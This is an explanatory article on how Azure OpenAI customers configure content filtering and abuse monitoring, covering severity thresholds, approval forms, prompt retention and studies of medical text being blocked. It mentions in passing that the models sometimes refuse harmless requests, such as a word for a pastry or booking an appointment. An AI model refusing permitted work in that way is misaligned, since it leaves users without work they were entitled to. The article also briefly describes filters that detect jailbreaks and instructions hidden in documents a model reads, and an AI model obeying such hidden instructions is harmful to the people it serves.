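# How Azure OpenAI customers can change content filtering and abuse monitoring

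## Azure OpenAI and its two default safeguards

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Businesses use it to build software that sends a model text or an image (the prompt) and receives text, code, an image or speech in return (the completion). Microsoft introduced the service in November 2021 and made it generally available in January 2023, when it offered models including GPT-3.5 and the image generator DALL-E 2. *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) presented three much newer OpenAI models to the same business customers in September 2026.

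Azure OpenAI turns on two safeguards for every customer by default. A content filter checks each prompt and completion and can block it. Abuse monitoring looks for repeated or serious misuse across a customer's requests, and Microsoft employees may review flagged prompts. Customers can loosen the filter to a point on their own, but they need Microsoft's permission to loosen it further or to change abuse monitoring.

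Microsoft, not OpenAI, runs the models. On its data-privacy page, last revised in October 2025, Microsoft states that the models do not interact with OpenAI's own services, such as ChatGPT, and that prompts and completions "are NOT available to OpenAI". It also states that OpenAI does not use them to improve its models, and that the models do not store them. Some optional features store conversation history in the customer's Azure account, where the customer can delete it. These are Microsoft's statements about its own systems, and a contract, the Data Protection Addendum, governs how it processes the data. If they are accurate, customers' concerns about who reads their prompts apply to Microsoft's staff, not OpenAI's.

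Microsoft often changes the names of its AI products. Azure OpenAI is now part of Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building with AI models, which was previously called Azure AI Studio and then Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft divides Foundry's catalogue of more than 1,900 models into "Models sold by Azure", which it hosts and sells under its own terms, and models from "partners and community". Slightly older pages use the name "Azure Direct Models" for the first group, and Microsoft treats the two names as equivalent. According to Microsoft's *Foundry Models frequently asked questions*, this group includes OpenAI's models and selected models from other developers. Microsoft also now calls a set of content filtering controls a "guardrail", usually followed by "previously content filters" in brackets.

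### The path of a request

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that summarises injury claims. An employee pastes in a claim, and the insurer's program sends it to Azure as a prompt. The content filter runs it through classifiers, which are models trained to recognise kinds of harmful material such as violence. If the claim reaches the current severity threshold, the filter can block it. Otherwise the model writes a summary, and the filter checks that too before the insurer's program receives it. The employee waits for these checks because they run as part of the request.

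Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across a customer's requests. One description of a crushed hand means very little, but a long run of requests for gore might mean that someone is misusing the insurer's account. Microsoft uses algorithms and rules of thumb to look for "recurring content and/or behaviors" that suggest a breach of its terms. If they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and completions for review, first by software and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. A customer could come under review even if every prompt passes the filter. Microsoft can respond to abuse by slowing down or suspending the customer's access to the service, rather than by blocking a single answer.

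### Refusals that neither approval removes

A request may also fail for a third reason, which is easy to mistake for the filter. OpenAI trains its models to decline some requests, and that training remains part of the model wherever it is deployed. In its transparency note for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft says that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are better able to apply safety rules themselves. It lists the content filter and abuse detection separately, as Microsoft's own additions. Microsoft made the same distinction when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, describing Foundry's controls as a complement to OpenAI's "model-level work".

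A refusal usually reaches the user as an ordinary apology that doesn't show where it came from. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) reported that he had turned off all his content filters, but GPT-4.1 still apologised and declined when the whole prompt was the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake with a sweet bean filling. The request went through when he wrote the first part of the word in a different Japanese script. A support moderator replied that the cause was "likely" a refusal inside the model, independent of the filter that customers can configure, and suggested adding context to the prompt.

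This diagnosis is a guess based on one forum thread. The service also marked the response "incomplete", which is odd for a refusal that the model had finished writing, so there may have been another cause. Whatever the cause, turning off the filter removes classifiers that are separate from the model, and ending human review changes who may read the prompts, but neither changes the model itself. A customer who gets both approvals and still sees refusals will have to reword the prompts or try another model.

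### Two permissions, two forms

Microsoft's "modified content filtering" permission lets a customer turn the content filter partly or fully off. Its "modified abuse monitoring" permission lets a customer use the service without human review or the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring. As of June 2026, all customers could adjust the filter's severity thresholds, but Microsoft accepted requests for either permission only from customers who had a Microsoft account team or were in an eligible programme. Each permission has its own request form.

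Modified content filtering and modified abuse monitoring are separate, and a customer who has one does not automatically have the other. A company that screens violent posts for a social network might want the content filter off, because it would block the posts the company has to process. Modified content filtering allows this, but Microsoft may still store the company's flagged prompts and have employees read them. A law firm with confidential files might want modified abuse monitoring, which prevents Microsoft's reviewers from reading its prompts. The content filter would still block material as before, and automated review may continue too. If the firm's files include graphic evidence from criminal trials, it may well need both modifications.

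### Limited Access, then and now

Both permissions are part of Limited Access, a wider scheme under which Microsoft offers certain AI features only to customers it has approved. The scheme also covers features such as face identification, and for its first few years it covered all of Azure OpenAI.

When Azure OpenAI became generally available in January 2023, Microsoft required developers to apply for access and describe what they meant to build. CIO Dive reported at the time that Microsoft might refuse uses with a high potential for misuse, such as an app in which anonymous users could generate unconstrained content on any topic. In July 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* still restricted the service to approved enterprise customers and partners, who had to attest to every use they would make of it and submit another form to add a use. Microsoft's *Code of conduct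 for Azure OpenAI Service* forbade them to go beyond the uses they had declared.

Microsoft seems to have dropped the general requirement between late July and late September 2024. The best evidence for the date is a support thread, *Azure OpenAI registration forms are closed or not working*, which Shitrit (2024) started on 20 July to complain that the links to the form were dead. A Microsoft employee replied the next day with a link for applying. On 24 September another user, who had found the form closed, quoted Microsoft's documentation as now making "all Azure customers" eligible. In February 2025, Efff dd (2025) asked in *OpenAI per Subscription* whether the old form had gone, and a volunteer moderator confirmed that it had. Microsoft did not update all its pages promptly, and as late as July 2025 its general answers about Limited Access still listed Azure OpenAI itself.

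In place of the general form came registration for particular models, often the most capable ones:

- Customers had to register for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.
- For GPT-5, in September 2025, Microsoft (2025) required registration for the full model but not for its mini, nano and chat versions. Customers who already had access to the earlier o3 did not need to ask again.
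- Microsoft also required registration that month for GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming.
- GPT-6 Astra started out behind a gate as well. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would reach customers first through the Foundry Limited Access Program.

As of June 2026, Microsoft asks customers to register only if they want to use a model designated as Limited Access or to modify the content filter or abuse monitoring. Other customers no longer have to tell Microsoft in advance what they are building. Microsoft therefore relies more on the two safeguards to catch misuse, so a request to turn one off is more significant than it was in 2023, when Microsoft had already vetted every customer.

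### What customers still owe Microsoft

Customers must follow Microsoft's rules on use whatever approvals they hold. The rules are in the Product Terms, which are the contract for Microsoft's online services, and in an additional Code of Conduct. Version 2.0 of the Code, dated 1 April 2025, requires customers to test their applications continuously, keep them under human oversight, tell people when they are dealing with AI output, give users a way to report abuse, and put "strong technical controls on inputs and outputs". The last requirement is most demanding for customers who have turned off the content filter, because they must supply their own controls.

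The Code also bans certain classes of content, including sexual content involving children, sexually explicit material, praise for terrorism and working malware. These bans apply "regardless of content filter settings", so a customer can still break the Code with text that modified filters let through.

Some of the bans are very broad. Microsoft prohibits content that "describes" graphic violence, which, read literally, would include the transcript of a murder trial. The Code introduces its content rules as aimed at uses that "can inflict harm". This presumably leaves some room for uses such as court reporting, but Microsoft judges how much. The only explicit exception to the content rules lets customers produce forbidden content to build and test safety systems, and they may use that content only for internal evaluation and reporting. One of the Code's other rules does make an exception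 for approved customers. It bars customers from identifying people by their faces or voices "except to the extent" that Microsoft has approved them for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring.

Microsoft can withdraw the service, at its sole discretion, from a customer it believes has broken these rules. Customers who change the safeguards may also lose legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims over what the models generate, but for Azure OpenAI the promise applies only if the customer has implemented every mitigation the documentation requires, according to Microsoft's answers on Foundry Models.

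### Models outside the scheme

The two permissions apply only to Models sold by Azure, which excludes most of the Foundry catalogue. Microsoft hosts many partners' language models with a default content filter that the customer can switch off. It describes a toggle on the deployment page and does not mention an approval. The approval requirement for OpenAI's models is therefore not a general policy for language models on Azure.

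Anthropic's Claude models are the most prominent case. Microsoft classes Claude as a partner offering and a "Non-Microsoft Product", which customers buy through the Azure Marketplace. In April 2026, Meyer asked on the support forum what Anthropic keeps of customers' prompts (*Clarification Need*, 2026). A moderator answered that Anthropic processed prompts on its own infrastructure and that no single document set out how long it retained them. In June, Microsoft announced a version of Claude hosted on Azure. Anthropic also operates this version and is the data processor, which means it handles prompts on the customer's behalf.

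According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, as of November 2026, customers can run some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, on either Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure, while others, such as Claude Fable 5.2, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Either way, Anthropic's safety systems flag content and Anthropic's people review it. Accounts differ on where flagged content goes when Claude runs on Azure. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure for Anthropic's review, and quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Claude in Foundry over the data arrangements. According to Anthropic's November page, flagged content stays in storage on Azure, and only operational data, such as classifier scores and billing records, goes elsewhere. Anthropic may have changed the arrangement in between, or InfoQ may have read too much into the earlier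 wording.

Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring doesn't help that bank, because Microsoft isn't doing the monitoring. The nearest equivalent for Claude is zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no prompts or completions once a request is complete. In June 2026, Microsoft described zero data retention as available for "high-sensitivity workloads".

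## How the content filter works and which settings need approval

The content filter's classifiers look for four kinds of harm in text and images. Microsoft defined them broadly in June 2026:

- Hate covers discriminatory language about a person or group, and also harassment and bullying.
- Sexual content covers sexual acts and abuse, but also language about anatomy and romantic relationships.
- Violence covers acts meant to injure or kill, and also weapons, stalking and terrorism.
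- Self-harm covers injuring or killing oneself, and also eating disorders.

In each category, the classifiers rate content as safe, low, medium or high. Low is for mild material, such as prejudiced views or mild violence in fiction. Medium includes graphic depictions and bullying. High is for explicit depictions, extremist material and content that endorses serious harm. The filter never blocks content rated safe.

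By default, the filter blocks medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and completions, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. The default may be stricter for models that generate images. In May 2026, Microsoft listed their threshold as low on a page for Foundry's older portal, but in June it listed the threshold as medium on a newer page.

When the filter blocks something, the customer's program receives either an error or a response labelled "content_filter", along with the category responsible, so a block is fairly easy to tell apart from a refusal by the model. In a chat, the harm classifiers check the user's latest message, and each check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's June 2026 instructions. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers on eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese)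 and warns that they may be less accurate in others.

### Thresholds, labels and switching off

Customers can set a different threshold for each category, with separate settings for prompts and completions. A hospital might loosen the filter for sexual content, because its staff have to discuss anatomy, and keep the strictest setting for hate. The table shows the choices Microsoft listed in December 2025, which are consistent with its June 2026 rules.

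| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Block from low | Low, medium and high | Any customer |
| Block from medium (default) | Medium and high | Any customer |
| Block high only | High | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the service returns labels | Approved customers |
| No filter | Nothing | Approved customers |

The labels, or annotations, show the severity in each category and whether the filter blocked the content. Customers don't need approval to see them. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the service can return labels even for severity levels that the customer has chosen not to block. A customer on "high only" can therefore see which of its prompts the classifiers rated low or medium. "Annotate only" also lets high-severity content through. A company that screens violent posts might use the labels to sort the posts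 by severity.

An approved customer can turn off one category, such as violence, and leave the other three on.

Microsoft's 2026 documentation reverses the descriptions of the thresholds. It calls "low" the "least restrictive" setting and "high" the "most restrictive", although "low" flags the most content and "high" the least. The December 2025 page correctly describes blocking from low as the strictest configuration. The mistake also affects Microsoft's advice to customers whose legitimate content is blocked, which suggests that the severity level may be "too restrictive" and gives "High blocking" as the example. A customer who responded by moving from "high" to "low" would have more content blocked.

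Customers seem to see different wording in the product. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (April 2026) accurately described the high-only setting as "Lowest blocking", but complained that the service still declined harmless requests, such as booking a medical appointment. The reply was an apology in ordinary words rather than a filter error, so the model itself may have refused.

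### Other filters and the copyright indemnity

Microsoft also offers filters that look for other problems and have no severity levels. Any customer can turn these on or off, or set them to label content without blocking it:

- A filter for direct prompt attacks, often called jailbreaks, looks for users who try to talk the model out of its rules. It is on by default.
- A filter for indirect attacks looks for malicious instructions hidden in documents that the model reads, such as emails. It is off by default, and the customer has to mark which parts of a prompt are documents.
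- Two filters for protected material look for known text, such as song lyrics, and for code that matches public sources. Both are on by default.
- Filters for personal information and for answers that the source documents don't support were still in preview in December 2025, and off by default.

Customers can also block particular words with their own lists. Image generators have further default checks, including for depictions of public figures and deceptive images of political candidates.

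Some of these filters are conditions of Microsoft's promise to defend customers against intellectual-property claims, which it calls the Customer Copyright Commitment. Microsoft (2024) also promised to pay any resulting judgments or settlements, as long as customers had used its built-in guardrails and content filters. The detailed conditions are in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. As of April 2026, they depended on what the customer's application produced:

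- Every application needs a system message (standing instructions to the model) that tells the model to avoid copyright infringement. The customer must also test whether the application reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant problem, and keep a report.
- Applications for open-ended writing, such as journalism or writing assistance, must block both prompt attacks and protected text. Labelling is not enough.
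- Applications that generate code must block prompt attacks. They can either block protected code or only label it, but a customer who chooses labels must comply with any licence that the label cites.

Microsoft lists no additional filters for image generation. If Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing feature, customers have six months to comply. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it has to show that it met the conditions.

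The commitment also has an exception for asynchronous filtering, a faster mode in which the filter may flag text after the user has received it. The commitment doesn't cover protected text flagged late, and it covers code flagged late only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

None of the conditions involves filters for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. Under this list, a customer approved to turn off those filters could keep its indemnity if it left the relevant copyright and prompt-attack filters on. The 2024 promise was worded more broadly, but Microsoft presents the list as the requirements for keeping coverage.

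### Where a setting takes effect

A customer creates a filter configuration on an Azure resource (the customer's own instance of the service) and attaches it to one or more deployments, which are copies of a model that the customer's programs can call. One company could therefore run a strict deployment for a public chatbot and a looser one for its fraud investigators. Customers can't edit Microsoft's default guardrail, so they make and assign their own. Without approval, they can change but not delete the controls for the four harm categories.

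Programs can also choose a configuration for a single request by naming it in a header called "x-policy-id". This overrides the deployment's setting, so a request can use a looser filter than the deployment's. If the name doesn't match an existing configuration, the service returns an error. The header doesn't work for chats that include images, where the service uses the default filter. If a customer uses the header to loosen the filter, a request that succeeds as text may fail once a user adds an image.

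Agents, programs in which a model can use tools such as a search engine, have separate rules. As of June 2026, guardrails for agents were in preview and applied only to agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. An agent uses its model's guardrail by default. If the customer gives the agent its own guardrail, that one replaces the model's completely, even if the model's guardrail is stricter.

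Microsoft gives the example of a model that blocks only high-severity violence and an agent that blocks violence of low severity and above. The agent's setting applies to the user's messages and the final answer. But the agent's guardrail has no violence control for tools, so the filter doesn't check for violence in what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool sends back. A customer who has configured a model's filter could therefore lose some of that protection by building an agent on the model.

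Agents can't use "annotate only", the setting that labels content without blocking it. A company approved for that setting would still have to choose between blocking and no filter for its agents, at least under the June rules.

Large organisations may want to restrict what their developers choose. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* described how administrators can use Azure Policy, a tool for setting rules across an organisation's cloud resources, to require guardrails such as harmful-content filtering. Administrators can also see which agents and models break those rules. A bank could use this to keep every department on the default filter, even though Microsoft lets any customer loosen it.

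### A history text and a court transcript

Suppose a museum wants a model to summarise a neutral account of the Rwandan genocide. Microsoft's severity tables class "Historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification" as medium-severity violence, so the default filter would block the account. The museum can fix this without approval by changing its violence setting to "high only". It must change the setting for both prompts and completions, because the summary will mention the genocide too.

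In practice, the default filter might let the account through. The same tables list history and education among the "safe contexts" for language about violence, but don't explain how to tell a safe historical text from a medium-severity one. The classifiers are also trained models, so they may not follow the tables exactly. The museum would have to test some of its own texts to find out.

A law firm summarizing the transcript of a rape trial may find that the filter blocks parts of it. Microsoft rates detailed descriptions of "violent sexual abuse and rape" as high severity in the sexual category, and the loosest setting available to every customer still blocks high-severity content. Some testimony might pass, because Microsoft rates personal experiences of trauma "with some graphic content" as low. But the firm can't know in advance which pages will be blocked, and a summary that omits a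 witness could be worse than no summary. To process such transcripts reliably, the firm needs Microsoft's approval to turn off filtering for the sexual category or set it to "annotate only", and Microsoft can refuse.

The text tables name education, media, official statistics, history, medicine and science as safe contexts, along with "other similar contexts", which might include the law. Only the table for hateful images names legal contexts. Some legal subjects could also reach high severity without any graphic detail, because Microsoft's examples of high-severity violence include content that "references" forced labour, domestic servitude or stalking. Read literally, that would cover an ordinary indictment for any of these crimes.

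### How often the filter blocks legitimate work

The best published figures come from medicine. *MedAlign* (2023) tested how well language models follow clinicians' instructions about real patient records. Fifteen clinicians wrote 983 instructions, and the researchers matched 303 of them to the records of 276 patients at one hospital. When they ran GPT-4 through Azure, the filter stopped at least one version of the model from answering 44 of the 303 instructions (about 15%).

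The researchers thought descriptions of anatomy in the records probably triggered the filter. One phrase that triggered it was "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue", about a baby who had trouble breastfeeding. The filter could block a request even when the instruction was harmless. It stopped one version of GPT-4 from answering whether a patient had ever taken a statin, a common cholesterol-lowering drug, presumably because of something in the attached record.

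These blocks lowered GPT-4's score. One version read up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of a record at once and answered about 60% of all the questions correctly, or about 70% when the 44 blocked questions were excluded. Another version read each record in pieces. Excluding blocked questions raised its score by only 3.3 percentage points, probably because it could still answer from the other pieces when the filter blocked one. Customers can split long documents in the same way without Microsoft's approval.

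A smaller study had far fewer blocks. In 2024, *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* used GPT-4 on Azure to search 200 emergency-department notes for signs that patients had been in prison. The filter prevented a usable answer for three notes, or 1.5%. Text length may explain much of the difference, since a single note is less likely than a long patient record to contain a phrase that triggers the filter.

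Two other medical studies provide similar evidence but are harder to interpret. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* reported in July 2026 that default moderation on a hospital's GPT-4 service had blocked prompts as violent, which the team fixed with a custom configuration. The moderation was probably Azure's filter, and the paper doesn't give the number of blocked prompts. In 2025, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* compared three chatbots on questions based on calls to a clinic. When the researchers excluded the questions that the Azure chatbot couldn't answer "due to its restricted configuration", 168 questions remained, and the gap between Azure and the best chatbot narrowed to 79% correct for Azure and 84% for the best. The restriction may have been the content filter or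 another limit on that chatbot.

The 15% and 1.5% figures are for GPT-4, and Microsoft may have changed its classifiers since. *MedAlign*'s count also doesn't separate medium from high ratings, so it's unclear how many of the 44 questions would have passed at "high only". The distinction matters because a hospital whose records rarely rate above medium can change the threshold instead of seeking approval.

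Few, if any, published measurements cover legal text, and none of these four studies tested it. Before applying for approval, a law firm could run a sample of its own files at "high only" and count the blocks. It should choose the sample carefully, because prompts the filter flags may also count as signals for abuse monitoring.

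## How abuse monitoring works and what approval turns off

Abuse monitoring uses the same kind of severity ratings as the content filter, but to score a customer's overall pattern of use. According to Microsoft's July 2025 description, the score depends partly on how often the classifiers detect harmful content. Microsoft mentioned no exception for content that the filter lets through, so a customer who has loosened the filter to "high only" may still raise its score with medium-severity prompts that pass.

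### From a flagged prompt to a suspension

The score rises with the frequency and severity of the harmful content, and with signs that someone is producing it on purpose, such as repeated attempts to jailbreak the model. The trend and urgency of the pattern also affect the score, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it measures them or what score leads to a review.

Suppose the law firm that summarises rape trials has permission to turn off the sexual-content filter. Its prompts would contain a lot of high-severity content, which would raise its score. They probably wouldn't contain jailbreak attempts, and that would help keep the score down, but the firm has no way to work out what its score is.

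Prompts and completions can be sampled for review because the classifiers flagged them as harmful, because they belong to a suspicious pattern, or for both reasons. Automated review comes first and includes language models that check whether the original finding was right. Microsoft states that this review doesn't store the prompts or use them for training.

Microsoft employees sometimes take over when the software can't classify a complex case with enough confidence, or when the automated system isn't available. They follow set guidelines and can confirm or correct the earlier finding. The law firm's transcripts could easily be complex cases, because graphic testimony may look like forbidden content out of context. If so, some of the firm's most sensitive files would be among the most likely to be read by a person.

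If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer can usually explain what happened, or fix the problem and take steps to stop it recurring. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer doesn't deal with the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

As of August 2026, *For Online Services*, a part of Microsoft's Product Terms, lets the company limit a customer's access without first proving a breach, as long as it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the customer has broken its rules. When Microsoft suspends a service under its Acceptable Use Policy, it promises to do so only as far as reasonably necessary. It also promises reasonable notice, unless it believes it must act immediately.

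Microsoft explained in March 2024 that abuse monitoring analyses an Azure resource as a whole, not the individual users of the customer's application. A single user can therefore get the customer into trouble. For example, if one person spends a week trying to get a shop's chatbot to produce violent pornography, the signals count towards the shop's resource.

Microsoft offers a separate tool for finding that person. The shop can attach an identifier to each user's requests, and the tool scores the users and reports those who may be abusing the service. Microsoft forbids customers to put sensitive personal information in the identifier. It still listed this reporting as a preview feature in November 2026.

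### Who can read stored prompts

Human review requires stored prompts, because reviewers read them after the request is over. According to the October 2025 version of Microsoft's data-privacy page, the company keeps a separate data store for this purpose in each geography (a large area such as the United States) where it offers the model. Within each store, it separates the data "logically" by Azure resource, which normally means that software keeps customers' data apart, though the data may be on shared machines.

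Microsoft stores any prompts it keeps for abuse monitoring in the geography of the customer's resource, even if the customer's deployment processes requests elsewhere. With a "Global" deployment, for example, Azure could process a French hospital's prompt in the United States, but Microsoft would store any copy for abuse monitoring in the geography the hospital chose for its resource.

Microsoft also limits its employees' access to the data. They may open a prompt only if the monitoring system has flagged it or if it is part of a potentially abusive pattern. They look up individual requests by ID number and must use secure workstations, which are computers reserved for sensitive work. A team manager has to approve their access, which Microsoft grants when they need it ("just in time") rather than permanently.

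Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) are also located there. Microsoft makes no such promise for other places, so a law firm with a deployment in London or Zurich can't assume its reviewers would be local.

These controls should make casual browsing difficult, but an authorised employee can still read a confidential prompt that the system has flagged, since that is the purpose of the review. Microsoft's data-privacy page doesn't mention any way for customers to find out whether anyone has opened their prompts.

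### How long Microsoft keeps prompts

Microsoft used to publish a clear retention rule. In September 2024, its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that the service stored all prompts and completions, including unflagged ones, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The rule was probably older than this version, because Microsoft's list of that month's changes doesn't mention retention.

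People once did all the reviewing. In an older description, Microsoft calls this step "Human Review and Decision" and says employees assess the flagged material, with no automated review first. Microsoft added AI review to its data-privacy page on 18 November 2024.

The 30-day rule disappeared from the page at around the same time. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a 22 February post on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that an archived copy of the page from September 2024 included the rule but the current page didn't. Simon couldn't find the figure on any related page and asked for a document confirming it. A Microsoft employee replied two days later that the service still kept prompts for up to 30 days, but referred Simon only to the general Data Protection Addendum for details.

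Microsoft's change log doesn't record the removal. Microsoft may have dropped the sentence when it added AI review, since software can check prompts as they arrive and doesn't need a month of stored text. But the employee's answer suggests that Microsoft continued the practice after removing the sentence, at least for a while.

The October 2025 revision added clarifications about abuse monitoring but no retention period. It refers to a store where Microsoft keeps prompts and completions "for human review", without repeating that Microsoft stores "all" prompts. This wording could mean that the store holds everything or only the material the system has selected.

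One change in the wording suggests that Microsoft may now store more prompts. In 2024, reviewers could open only data that the system had flagged, but they can now also open prompts that form part of a suspicious pattern. A pattern takes several requests to emerge, so Microsoft may need to keep the early ones before it knows they matter. It's unclear from the text whether it does this or starts storing prompts only once a pattern appears. A company that has to tell a regulator or its clients what Microsoft stores, and for how long, should get the current answer from Microsoft in writing.

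### What modified abuse monitoring changes

Modified abuse monitoring turns off storage and human review, but the rest of the system can keep running. The table combines the rules Microsoft published in July and October 2025.

| Part of abuse monitoring | By default | With modified abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review | A sample of prompts and completions | May continue, at the time of the request |
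| Storage for human review | Yes | No |
| Human review | When necessary | No |
| Email about suspected abuse | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on access | Possible | Possible |

Approval applies to a particular Azure subscription, an account that groups a customer's resources for billing and management. If a law firm gets approval for its main subscription but its developers test the software on real files in another, Microsoft may still store those files and have employees read them.

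Microsoft once described the permission more broadly. In September 2024, it called the permission "an exemption from abuse monitoring and human review" and offered it to customers who couldn't let Microsoft process their data for abuse detection. By March 2025, Microsoft was offering it to customers who couldn't let the company store their prompts and have people review them. A customer whose rules forbid any processing for abuse detection, even by software, therefore can't rely on the current permission to prevent it.

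In its October 2025 instructions, Microsoft still refers to customers it has approved "to turn off abuse monitoring", although it explains on the same page that automated review may continue.

If automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again, to reduce the risk of further limits. The customer can presumably refuse. A law firm might therefore have to choose between letting Microsoft's employees read its clients' files and risking the loss of the service in the middle of a case.

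Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, though it gives no figures. The warning makes sense because, by default, people can judge the cases that are hardest for the software to classify, and modified abuse monitoring removes that review. The software could then miss real abuse, or mistake a court transcript for abuse with nobody at Microsoft to correct the error.

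Microsoft therefore tells approved customers to be ready to answer its emails if they want to avoid an interruption. To answer them, the law firm would probably need its own record of what it sent, because Microsoft wouldn't have stored a copy for its reviewers. If the firm didn't keep a record either, it would find it hard to show that an alarm was false.

Microsoft can review and withdraw approval after granting it. Under its November 2026 terms, Microsoft can ask a customer to confirm that its registration information is still correct, and the customer has ten business days to respond. If Microsoft decides that a customer no longer qualifies, it gives 12 months' notice before withdrawing approval, unless security, legal or performance reasons require it to act faster.

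### Checking that storage is off

Customers can check whether Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. In the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their resources, they open the resource's overview page and select "JSON view", which shows its settings as structured text. If storage is off, the list of capabilities should include "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Azure's command-line tool provides the same information and makes it easier to check many resources at once.

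The "ContentLogging" entry appears only when storage is off. When storage is on, the entry is missing rather than set to "true". If an administrator can't find the entry, Microsoft may still be storing prompts, even if the customer has received approval.

The check shows only a setting in Microsoft's system, so the customer still has to trust that the system follows it. It doesn't show whether automated review is running or whether other parts of Azure OpenAI are keeping copies of the same prompts.

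### What Azure may still store

The content filter isn't one of the parts that keep copies. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated in April 2026 that the company doesn't store prompts or completions for filtering. But several optional features do store them, and modified abuse monitoring doesn't change that. Microsoft listed these in October 2025:

- The Responses API, an interface for building conversations and multi-step tasks, stores the history of messages. Microsoft describes this as necessary for conversations with more than one turn.
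- The Assistants API, which was in preview, stores similar histories in what Microsoft calls threads.
- Stored completions, also in preview, saves prompts together with the model's answers. Customers can use the pairs to test a model or to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.
- Customers can also upload files for fine-tuning or for batch processing, in which the service works through a large set of requests when it has capacity.

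This data is stored in the customer's own part of Azure, in the same geography as the resource. Microsoft encrypts it, and the customer can add its own encryption key and delete the data at any time. Features in preview may not offer all of these protections.

The customer therefore has far more control over this data than over the store for human review, but the data is still stored in the customer's account. Suppose the law firm has promised a client that no system will retain their documents. If the firm's developers build a chat tool on the Responses API, the tool could break that promise even though "ContentLogging" reads "false". The firm would have to check how each feature is set up and delete any data the feature had stored.

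Preview models need a separate check because Microsoft warns that their privacy practices, including abuse monitoring, may differ. Under the preview terms it updated in November 2026, Microsoft may store what customers send to previews of generative AI features, and the output, to look for abuse. Its employees may review data that the automated systems flag, unless the documentation or terms for that preview explicitly rule this out.

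It is unclear whether the general promise of no human review for approved customers is explicit enough to cover preview models. A customer with confidential files should get an answer from Microsoft before sending them to a preview model, or wait for the finished version. Microsoft doesn't intend previews for live use.

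## Who gets approval, and the trade-off between confidentiality and detecting misuse

Customers apply for modified content filtering and modified abuse monitoring on separate forms, although one form covered both in February 2023. They choose their intended use from a list and give a work email address, because Microsoft denies applications from personal ones. In its April 2026 answers about Limited Access, Microsoft said it would reply within five to ten business days, but that some reviews take longer. Approved customers get an email and can use the new settings immediately.

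Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for US public bodies, has its own registration. Microsoft's undated form, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*, requires customers to register before using Azure OpenAI at all, as commercial customers had to until 2024.

Some applicants wait longer than Microsoft promises. 坂井 (2025), in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, described applying for modified abuse monitoring on 14 May and getting an email that promised a review within about ten business days. By 3 June, Microsoft had neither made a decision nor answered a follow-up email. A support moderator then said that only customers with a Microsoft account team could get approval, and suggested asking the sales team about becoming such a customer.

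### Who can apply

That advice may not have helped, because Microsoft says in its published answers that it isn't accepting requests to become a managed customer (one with an account team). It doesn't explain there how it decides which customers get a team.

By June 2026, Microsoft was also accepting customers "under an eligible program", but it didn't name any programmes or specify the "additional requirements" that all applicants must meet. In its April answers, Microsoft invites customers without an account team to submit the usual form, and promises to contact them about any chance to join a programme. It tells unsuccessful applicants to discuss the programmes with their account team, but applicants rejected for not having an account team can't do that.

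Many customers ask Microsoft for zero data retention, which a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum said in January 2026 is available on Azure only through modified abuse monitoring. Approval may also depend on the type of contract. In November 2025, another moderator on the forum told a customer that modified abuse monitoring was open only to companies with an Enterprise Agreement or a Microsoft Customer Agreement, not to pay-as-you-go customers. In March 2026, the reply to Sindham (2026), in *Enable zero data retention*, said these contracts were "typically" necessary, with possible exceptions depending on the use and the state of the account.

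The eligibility page doesn't mention contract types, so the moderators may have been describing Microsoft's usual practice rather than a rule. In the March reply, the moderator also wrote that approval covers a single Azure resource, but Microsoft's documentation refers to an approved subscription. A customer with several resources should check the "ContentLogging" setting on each.

### Two refusals

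In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (January 2025) reported "constant problems" with filters that were too strict and a failed application to remove them completely. The post doesn't include a reason from Microsoft. A volunteer moderator guessed that the cause was Microsoft's responsible-AI policies and recommended applying again with more detail about the use and the safeguards.

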